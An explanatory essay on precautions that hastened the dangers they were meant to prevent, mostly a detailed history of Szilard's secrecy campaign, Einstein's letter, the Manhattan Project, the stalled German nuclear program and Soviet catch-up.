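# Risk-reduction efforts that accelerated the dangers they aimed to prevent

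## What it means for a precaution to speed up its own danger

A precaution is an action meant mainly to make a feared harm less likely or less severe. Some precautions appear to have hastened the harm. Physicists who feared a German atomic bomb helped start the American bomb program, and people who feared that artificial intelligence would escape human control founded companies that now compete to build it.

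*Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988) traces the suspicion that policies backfire from Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution in 1790 to the American critics of the 1980s who held that welfare payments produce poverty. Hirschman calls this the perverse effect, in which a policy pushes society in one direction but moves it in the opposite one. Acceleration is a narrower idea. It means making a danger arrive earlier, grow faster or spread to more actors than it otherwise would have.

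### Four conditions

A precaution has accelerated its own danger if four things are true:

1. The people who acted meant to reduce a particular danger, and named it.
2. That same danger then came sooner, grew or spread.
3. The action helped to cause this.
4. Without the action, the danger would have come later or not at all.

Historians can usually learn what people feared from letters and minutes, and what happened next from dates and stockpiles. Showing that the precaution contributed to the outcome is harder. Establishing what would have happened without the precaution is hardest, because nobody can observe it.

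An action can help cause an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. The philosopher David Lewis started in 1973 from roughly the idea that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a counterexample in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him; the second sees her pull the trigger and holds back. The first assassin's shot caused the death, but if she had stayed at home, the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway.

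In a similar case with laboratories instead of assassins, one laboratory builds a dangerous machine that a competitor would have built three months later. The first laboratory caused the machine to exist, but it accelerated the danger by only three months. So the counterfactual shows both whether the laboratory accelerated the danger and by how much. The acceleration is the date on which the danger would have come minus the date on which it came. Much of the argument over famous cases is about the size of that gap.

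To estimate what would have happened without an action, one has to decide what else to change in the imagined world. Lewis proposed changing as little as possible, by keeping the past as it was until just before the action, removing the action, and letting events run on from there. Under this rule, someone who asks what would have happened without a certain warning letter has to keep the war and the fear that moved the letter's writers. The same fear might have moved somebody else to write a month later.

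Many of the worst dangers, including nuclear war, have so far not happened, so a precaution can only have made them more or less likely. Lewis widened the definition to cover changes in probability. If someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter, and a passer-by turns up a dial that makes an explosion more likely, the passer-by helped to cause the explosion when it comes. The bomb might have gone off anyway, but the chance would have been much lower if the passer-by had left the dial alone.

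The atomic bomb shows how rough such estimates are. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, thinks it plausible that the physicists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, mainly because of the cost. At its peak the American project took 0.4 percent of national income in a single year, which a government at peace would have found harder to justify. This is reasonable, but it is a guess about budgets that no legislature ever debated. Anyone who thinks the early Cold War would have made the government willing to spend as much will estimate a smaller speed-up.

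### What acceleration is not

Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, restates Hirschman's terms for three ways a reform can go wrong. A perverse reform makes the original problem worse, a futile one has no noticeable effect on it, and one that creates jeopardy endangers some other goal. Only the first is acceleration, though the other two are often mistaken for it.

If a town piles sandbags along its river and floods anyway, the precaution was futile, but it did not make the water any higher. The English Poor Law of 1834, which Hirschman describes, illustrates jeopardy. Its supporters feared that relief for the poor was breeding idleness, so the law confined relief to workhouses, which humiliated the people who entered them and split up their families. Riots followed. These harms were serious, but they were different from the idleness the law was meant to prevent.

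A precaution can hasten its danger and still be worth taking. Ski patrols set off avalanches with explosives in the early morning, before anyone is on the slope. The avalanche comes sooner because of the patrol, and all four conditions hold, yet nobody thinks the patrol made a mistake. Someone can likewise believe that the physicists sped up the arrival of nuclear weapons and that they were right to do it. Whether people should have taken a precaution depends on what else was at stake, not just on whether it caused the danger to come sooner.

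Hirschman also warns that perverse effects occur far less often than critics claim. He says the claim flatters whoever makes it, because it implies that the analyst sees everything while ordinary people grope in the dark. According to most local accounts, a 1936 Colombian land reform had backfired completely because landowners evicted the tenants it was supposed to turn into owners. When Hirschman checked the record, he found that the law had done a good deal of what it was meant to do. Sunstein adds that such claims are often speculation without evidence.

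Hirschman argues that measures rarely backfire, partly because policy-making is repetitive. Officials see last year's results and correct course, so they tend to notice when a measure makes things worse. This reasoning fits minimum wages and bread prices much better than the first atomic bomb, which nobody could test on a small scale and then withdraw. His doubts are therefore a good reason to demand evidence in each case, but a weaker reason to expect one-off technological gambles to turn out fine.

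### Right at the time, harmful in the event

Suppose a government believes there is an even chance that a hostile rival is secretly building a terrible weapon. If only the rival gets the weapon, the harm is 100 units. The government can start a crash programme to get the weapon years sooner than ordinary effort would allow. This removes the danger of a rival monopoly, but it brings the weapon into the world early, which causes 20 units of harm whether or not the rival is building one.

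Waiting has an expected harm of 0.5 × 100, or 50 units, and sprinting does 20, so the government should sprint. Years later it learns that the rival had no programme, so the sprint did 20 units of harm and prevented none. The decision was harmful ex post (judged by how things turned out), even though it was right ex ante (judged by what people could know at the time).

With these numbers, a sprint is the better choice whenever the chance of a rival programme is above one in five. If a government discovers halfway through that the chance has fallen well below that level, and most of the harm still lies ahead, its original reasons no longer justify continuing. If the government could learn whether a rival programme exists before deciding, it would sprint only in the half of cases where one does, and the expected harm would drop from 20 to 10.

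Belfield applies the distinction to the bomb and calls the physicists "arguably right, ex ante". One commenter still found some hindsight bias in the essay, since in 1939 it was possible that the Nazis would be the only ones with nuclear weapons. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but emphasized how valuable better information would have been and the reasons the work continued after that information arrived.

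### Four routes

A precaution can speed up its danger in at least four ways. The people who are afraid may build the feared thing first, alarm a rival, or reveal that something is possible or worth wanting. They may also make a risky activity safe enough that people do much more of it. One action can do several of these at once. For example, a state that builds a new weapon out of fear also frightens its neighbours and proves that the weapon works.

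Some people build a dangerous technology because they expect someone to build it and want the first builder to be careful. This can be sound when a rival is close, but if the rival isn't hurrying, their own work determines how soon the danger arrives. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives a reason why even a comfortable leader can lose by hurrying. Suppose weapons come in generations, and no country can keep secrets for more than about one generation. A leader who innovates faster then gains no extra lead, because the discoveries leak faster too, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. If there is a last generation beyond which little improvement is possible, the leader reaches it early and everyone else catches up. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to advance only as fast as needed to keep an acceptable lead. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions,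 and it gives little reassurance to a leader who is unsure of the lead.

**Alarming a rival.** In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety alarm the other, whose response leaves both less safe. The term comes from Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, which describes a "vicious circle" in which groups with no authority above them gather power because they fear attack, making others insecure enough to prepare for the worst in turn. Jervis (1978) gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A householder can put bars on the windows without worrying anyone except burglars, but states have few such measures. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. The British saw the growing German fleet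 as a threat and often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

States can end up arming against each other even if none of them wants a fight. Jervis illustrates this with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but a hunter who doubts the others chases a rabbit instead. In the arms version, every state likes mutual disarmament best, but being the only one disarmed is the worst outcome, so a little distrust is enough to make all of them arm. Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian border before Russia did. The memorandum compared the cases where only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, but left out the case where neither did.

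The security dilemma is weaker where defence is easier than attack, and where a state could survive being cheated and so can wait and see. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) presents the spiral of fear as a theory about states that want only security. If the rival was bent on expansion anyway, its alarm at the precaution may have changed little.

A precaution can speed up its own danger by revealing what is possible or desirable. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, including the fact that something is possible. Some of these hazards lie in data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others lie in an idea alone. Knowing that a fission bomb works may help a capable team a great deal, because the team no longer has to fear that years of effort will come to nothing. Bostrom also describes attention hazards,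 in which every fact is already public and the harm comes from pointing out the important ones. An attacker has many options and little idea which are best, so defenders who publish a careful ranking of their own weaknesses do part of the attacker's search.

Suppressing information can also backfire. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former spy, turned it into a bestseller in the 1980s. Bostrom lists mechanisms but does not try to measure how common they are. On balance, he expects research into large risks to reduce them.

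**Making the activity safe enough to expand.** Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made the activity safer. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) traces the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970 and its first rigorous use to Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). Drivers value both speed and safety, and an airbag makes driving fast less dangerous because a crash at any given speed is less likely to injure them. They may drive as before and be safer, speed up enough to cancel the gain in safety, or speed up so much that they end up less safe than before. Theory alone does not determine which will happen.

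The evidence is mixed, and most of it does not show that safety measures increased overall harm. Peltzman found that the American safety rules of the 1960s led to more accidents but milder ones, so driver deaths stayed about the same. He later called the study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, but stood by the theory. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and detected no significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on collisions or injuries. But their original sample contained only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

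The evidence for risk compensation is weaker outside driving. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020) examined systematic reviews of helmets, HPV vaccination and two HIV prevention measures, and found no population-level support for the theory. They want it abandoned because opponents of useful health measures keep citing it.

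These studies mostly concern how individuals behave once they have protection. The use of a laboratory technique or the size of an industry can grow more than the amount one person cycles. Total risk is the risk per step times the number of steps, so a safeguard that halves the danger of each experiment still raises the total by half if three times as many experiments take place. Showing that this has happened requires evidence that the activity grew, that the safeguard caused the growth, and that the growth outweighed the protection, not just a claim that people became complacent.

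## Szilard's letter and the American decision to build the atomic bomb

The American atomic bomb is the most famous case of a precaution that may have hastened the danger it was meant to prevent, though Leo Szilard's letter probably sped up the bomb less than most people think. In the popular account, Szilard, a physicist who feared a German bomb, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, and the letter started the Manhattan Project, which produced the bombs of 1945. DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, a teaching page from the US National Archives, repeats this version. Szilard also spent much of 1939 and 1940 trying to stop physicists from publishing anything that would help Germany, and that campaign may have done some good.

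### The chain reaction and the secret patent

A uranium nucleus struck by a neutron may split into two smaller nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, about 2.5 new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes exactly one more, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor. If each causes two more, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and after 80 steps it reaches about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

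Szilard had thought of the chain reaction five years earlier. He was a Hungarian who had left Berlin soon after Hitler took power. In London in September 1933, he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed industrial atomic energy as "moonshine". As Szilard recalled in his *Reminiscences* (1968), he was crossing a street when he realized that if some element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he did not want the idea to become public. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

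The patent contained little worth hiding. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilard had designed neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Szilard did not know which element would work, and much of his scheme relied on clumps of two or four neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein also doubts that secrecy was Szilard's only purpose. In Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he says Szilard hoped a military patent would interest British officials enough to pay for research, which it did not.

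By December 1938 Szilard had given up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and saw at once that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad he had not begun the search in Britain, because his work might have led Germany to the bomb first.

### The attempt to stop publication

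Szilard now wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep quiet about chain reactions. He started with Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Italy for Columbia University in New York. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought fission would probably release too few neutrons, and he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard, quoted in Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), explained that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

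In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the other one most likely to find that fission releases neutrons. He said that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding.

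The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but after a long argument with Szilard and Edward Teller he deferred to the majority and had the Columbia papers held back. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect credit for discoveries but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished.

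Joliot-Curie refused. Weart reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews with his colleagues:

- He believed in open science and, like Fermi and Bohr, thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He was right about bombs made from tons of natural uranium, the only kind that anyone had then seriously considered.
- The request came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.
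- If somebody else broke the agreement, the French would lose the credit, and with it perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power.
- Papers circulating privately in four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

An American news service had also wrongly reported that a group in Washington had published the discovery. Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April the French announced that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. This figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and the War Office set up a secret project immediately afterwards (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic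 Bomb*). In Britain, George Thomson warned his government and began experiments with uranium.

The French paper brought these programmes forward, but probably not by much. Ord reports that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another once they had heard of fission, so German physicists would almost certainly have thought of it too. The measurement was harder, and Weart knows of only one other group, at Columbia, that was then doing a similar experiment. If both groups had withheld their results until September, when the war stopped publication in Britain, France and Germany, the Germans would have had to make the measurement themselves, which might have delayed them by some months.

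Szilard's campaign may also have drawn attention to what he wanted to hide. Wellerstein says the campaign failed but got other physicists thinking about weapons. But Szilard mostly approached people in countries that would fight Germany or already feared it, so the attention did little to help the Germans.

### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that uranium combined with graphite had a good chance of sustaining a chain reaction. He and the physicist Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so they drove to Long Island to find him. Einstein had never heard of a chain reaction in uranium but quickly understood it, and agreed to write to a Belgian minister. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, offered to deliver a letter to the president instead.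 Szilard drafted the letter and Einstein signed it.

The letter, dated 2 August 1939 and printed in PBS's *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". Einstein warned that one bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. His requests were modest. He suggested that the government help the physicists find private donors and perhaps get equipment from industrial laboratories, but he did not propose a government project to build a bomb.

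Sachs reached Roosevelt on 11 October, and the president set up a small Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army officer told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars, not weapons. Wigner replied that perhaps someone should then cut the army's budget. The officer gave way, and the committee promised $6,000 for graphite and other supplies, which arrived in the spring of 1940. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium since the previous June.

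### The British report

By about 1941, Wellerstein says, the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were too difficult to be worth the effort during the war. British research changed their minds.

The key question was the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a member of Joliot-Curie's circle, published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 if a surrounding layer reflected neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried such a bomb. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in England, estimated the critical mass of nearly pure uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and splits much more easily than the rest. They assumed the bomb would use fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, but a bomb that relied on them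 would blow itself apart before most of the uranium had reacted. Frisch and Peierls arrived at "a pound or two". American researchers did not consider a fast-neutron bomb until the British told them about it.

Frisch and Peierls sent their findings secretly to the British government, which formed the MAUD committee to examine them. The committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. Ord compares its estimates with the American results:

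| | MAUD estimate, 1941 | American result |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium per bomb | 10 kg of uranium-235 | 64 kg, enriched to 80 percent |
| Explosive force | 3,600 tons of TNT | about 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | at least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million |

The physics was accurate enough for planning, but the cost estimates were far too low, which may have made it easier to persuade Washington to build the bomb. Later that year, an American committee estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50–100 million, and even in late 1942 the official estimate for the whole project was only $400 million.

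Britain sent the report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence what the British had found, and both men pressed the case in Washington. They had to win over Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and his close colleague James Conant, a chemist. Conant had wanted to put uranium aside until the war was over. But in September 1941 he said that if someone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014).

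Bush briefed Roosevelt on the British findings on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, the president allowed Bush to move as fast as possible on research and explore construction with the army, but required him to get further permission before starting production. On 6 December, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an "all out" effort to the scientists in charge. Full-scale work began in September 1942, when the army appointed General Leslie Groves to lead the project and gave it top priority for supplies.

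### How much the letter hastened the bomb

Ord's spending figures show that the letter led to little funding. The government spent about $15 million on the bomb between October 1939 and September 1942, then about $1.8 billion over the next three years, more than a hundred times as much. Even the $15 million overstates the letter's effect, since it includes almost a year of spending after Roosevelt's approval in 1941. In December 1941 Lawrence received a single grant of $400,000, ten times the size of the contract Columbia had received a year before.

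Most of the money went to factories. The uranium plants and other facilities at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60 percent, the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, 20 percent, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos only 4 percent. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. The United States could afford this in wartime, since the whole project cost as much as nine days of its military spending. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar total of $1.89 billion for 1942 to 1945.

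Money is a poor measure of early research, though. All the scientific work came to only 8 percent of the cost, and a few thousand dollars of graphite could be enough to determine whether a reactor was possible. The time the letter saved matters more. Wellerstein thinks that without it a similar committee would have formed anyway, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission, and certainly by June 1940, when Bush's research organization took charge. On that view, the letter brought official work forward by at most eight months, during which the committee paid for very little. He doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without the letter.

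The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) gives more weight to Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939, calling it the first of many decisions that led to the bomb. But the later decisions may not have depended on it. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work. That could have sped up the bomb by a few months. But the committee could also have delayed it, since its chairman put the British report in a drawer.

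Two studies of Szilard's influence reach similar conclusions. Katja Grace wrote one in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. MIRI's *New report* summarizes her findings: the letter led to the Uranium Committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The other study, by Ord, credits Szilard with starting the American commitment, and Oliphant and Lawrence with turning it into a major one.

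*Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), an annotated collection, reports that Einstein called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life. If Wellerstein is right, Einstein blamed himself too much.

The larger charge against the physicists does not depend on Szilard's letter, because the precaution that hastened the bomb was mainly the British research and the American response to it. Ord describes fear of a German monopoly as a key motive for both the British and American programmes. If the British had not investigated the bomb, Conant might have got his way and the Americans might have set uranium aside until after the war.

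### Secrecy that may have worked

Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper explaining how a reactor might work, and asked the editor to delay printing it. He also used the paper to pressure the government. Einstein wrote to Sachs that the paper would be published unless somebody delayed it, and Sachs passed the letter to Roosevelt.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson tested the government's graphite and found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, head of the physics department, then asked Fermi to withhold it, and he did.

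In May the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. In June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection to bombs, published the discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then got journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and within weeks his committee, without any government involvement, controlled what American physicists published on the subject.

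Fermi's graphite measurement is the withheld result most likely to have mattered. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite and found it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned to heavy water, most of which came from one plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it would have shown the Germans that their result was wrong.

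This assumes that Bothe made a mistake which a more accurate figure would have exposed. The usual explanation is that air gaps between his graphite bricks spoiled the test and that he overlooked traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth argue instead that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained more boron than any that Fermi considered. According to the journal EPJ's summary of their work, Fermi got equally discouraging results in January 1941. Graphite became practical in America only later that year, after an exceptionally pure petroleum coke was discovered in Pennsylvania.

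If they are right, publishing the Columbia number would not have given the Germans usable graphite, though it might have encouraged them to look for a purer supply. The Germans might also have missed it. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that the Germans learned anything from it, though a result from Fermi would presumably have attracted more attention.

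Suppressing Turner's paper probably made even less difference to Germany, where physicists worked out the same idea by July 1940. But the Soviets learned about plutonium only in 1943, from spies, so the secrecy may have delayed them more than it delayed Germany, its intended target. It also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals.

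Even so, the campaign was a good bet given what was known at the time. It delayed credit for a few physicists, but it might have kept Germany from building a reactor. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

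## The German project that stalled and the Soviet bomb that followed

Germany fell behind mainly because its government never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. The American crash programme was therefore a mistaken race, since its supposed rival was not racing. The Allies had little firm evidence of this until late 1944. Meanwhile, their work was helping the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

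### The German project

In April 1939 Abraham Esau, who headed the physics division of Germany's Reich Research Council, gathered a group of scientists to study the uses of fission. They became known as the Uranium Club. When war broke out in September, the Army Ordnance Office took charge. Over the next two years a few dozen scientists experimented with model reactors and ways of separating uranium isotopes. Walker, a historian of the project, calls their progress modest and notes that Germany, which was winning, did not seem to need powerful new weapons.

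By December 1941 the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and an order was issued to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army decided that uranium research would not, and returned the project to the Research Council. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) examines the report that the army prepared for a review in February 1942. The report's introduction and conclusion praise plutonium as an explosive, but its technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret papers, contain no work on it.

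Later that month, the physicist Werner Heisenberg lectured Nazi officials on the power of fission (Noll, *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force*, 2013). According to Walker, Heisenberg did not promise a bomb in time for the war. He argued that Germany had to continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same.

Historian of the Soviet bomb David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the physicists were not serious. Speer kept supporting their research, but by one estimate it cost only 10 million marks over the whole war, whereas the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion.

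In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield gives three reasons for the German decision. Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was short of raw materials and workers. And Heisenberg could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

The first two reasons are well supported, but the third, fear for the atmosphere, probably isn't. It comes from Speer's memoirs, in which Heisenberg does not rule out the danger and Hitler dislikes the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Speer says the bomb project was abandoned because it would take too long, and Walker explains the decision without any fear for the atmosphere, as do Popp and colleagues.

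Historians still argue about whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, holds that this was a weapons programme and that the team knew what it was doing. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in Germany ever worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in Britain within days. Heisenberg's account of a uranium explosive took up half a page of a 42-page paper and actually described a runaway reactor. Both sides agree that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, so their dispute matters less than it seems for whether there was a race.

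The last German reactor experiment, in February 1945, came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction. It spaced pieces of uranium in a lattice through the heavy water, after years of experiments that mostly used layers. Allied troops overran the German team within weeks. Fermi's reactor in Chicago had sustained a chain reaction more than two years earlier, in December 1942.

Even with a working reactor, the Germans would have been far from a bomb. A reactor running on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. The first American heavy-water reactor used more than four times as much heavy water as the last German one and ran at 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making the 6 kilograms of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb would have taken more than 70 years.

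### What the Allies could have known

Ord finds it surprising that two countries so afraid of a German bomb did so little spying on Germany. They went to great lengths to sabotage the heavy-water plant in Norway, but not to find out how the Germans were using the heavy water. Preston (2017) describes how the Allies wrongly assumed from fragments of intelligence that the German government was trying to build a bomb.

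Some of the best evidence about the German project was in German scientific journals, which published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls read these journals in Britain for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. "On the whole, my findings were reassuring," he wrote. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, surveyed the most recent papers and again found little to alarm them. When General Groves took over the American project a month later, nearly all of its money was still unspent.

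According to *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, British intelligence also knew by that summer that Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. That pattern fits small experiments better than a large plant, although a large project might have started the same way.

None of this was proof. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, studied a German paper on uranium that suggested its authors were far behind, and warned that it could be a deliberate deception. Fuchs had raised the same possibility about an earlier paper. But a thorough investigation would have cost almost nothing compared with the factories. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never systematically studied German publications.

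The Americans eventually sent a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and find out what the Germans had done. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The mission later collected about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the early stages of bomb development.

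By then it was late to reconsider. The Americans spent about half of the project's money in 1944 alone, and the first reactor at Hanford had started up that September. Popp and colleagues think that with so much money and momentum behind the project, stopping was out of the question.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left the project at the end of 1944. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the bomb project*, he wrote that James Chadwick, the head of the team, had told him late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat had joined only to deter Hitler, so he asked to go home. People often describe him as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds.

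He recalled that the colleagues he talked to mostly wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. Few may have felt the decision was theirs to make. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small political committee, and Bush had told the scientists not to discuss it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him.

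Rotblat's account has some weaknesses. He published it forty years after the events, and he said he had agreed with Chadwick to cite worry about his wife in Poland as his reason for leaving. The worry was real, since he had lost contact with her and she did not survive the war, so a historian who finds this reason in a wartime file cannot tell whether it was a cover story or a large part of the truth. American security officers also suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, which may have made everyone more eager for him to leave.

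Rotblat also claimed that Groves said at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Only Rotblat reported the remark, but it is plausible because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists had thought of the bomb for themselves. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that one would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They relied on a paper that Peierls, despite some doubts, had published openly before he and Frisch wrote their secret memorandum. That February, Maslov (1941) made a last attempt to win support for a military programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, despite criticism from leading scientists in Moscow. The German invasion in June halted almost all such work.

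The Soviets now lacked a reason to spend scarce resources on a weapon that might not work. Allied research gave them several.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov guessed that there was a secret project from the absence of nuclear research in American journals. Ord dates the guess to 1940, but early 1942 is more likely. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, write that the papers stopped appearing at the end of 1940, which leaves little time for anyone to have noticed that year. In a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, Peierls connects Flerov's discovery with his April 1942 letter to Stalin.

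The earlier date may reflect Flerov's own experience. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. According to Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, American physicists deliberately didn't comment on this important paper. Flerov might later have seen their silence as a clue. Peierls doubts that the letter to Stalin would have been enough on its own.

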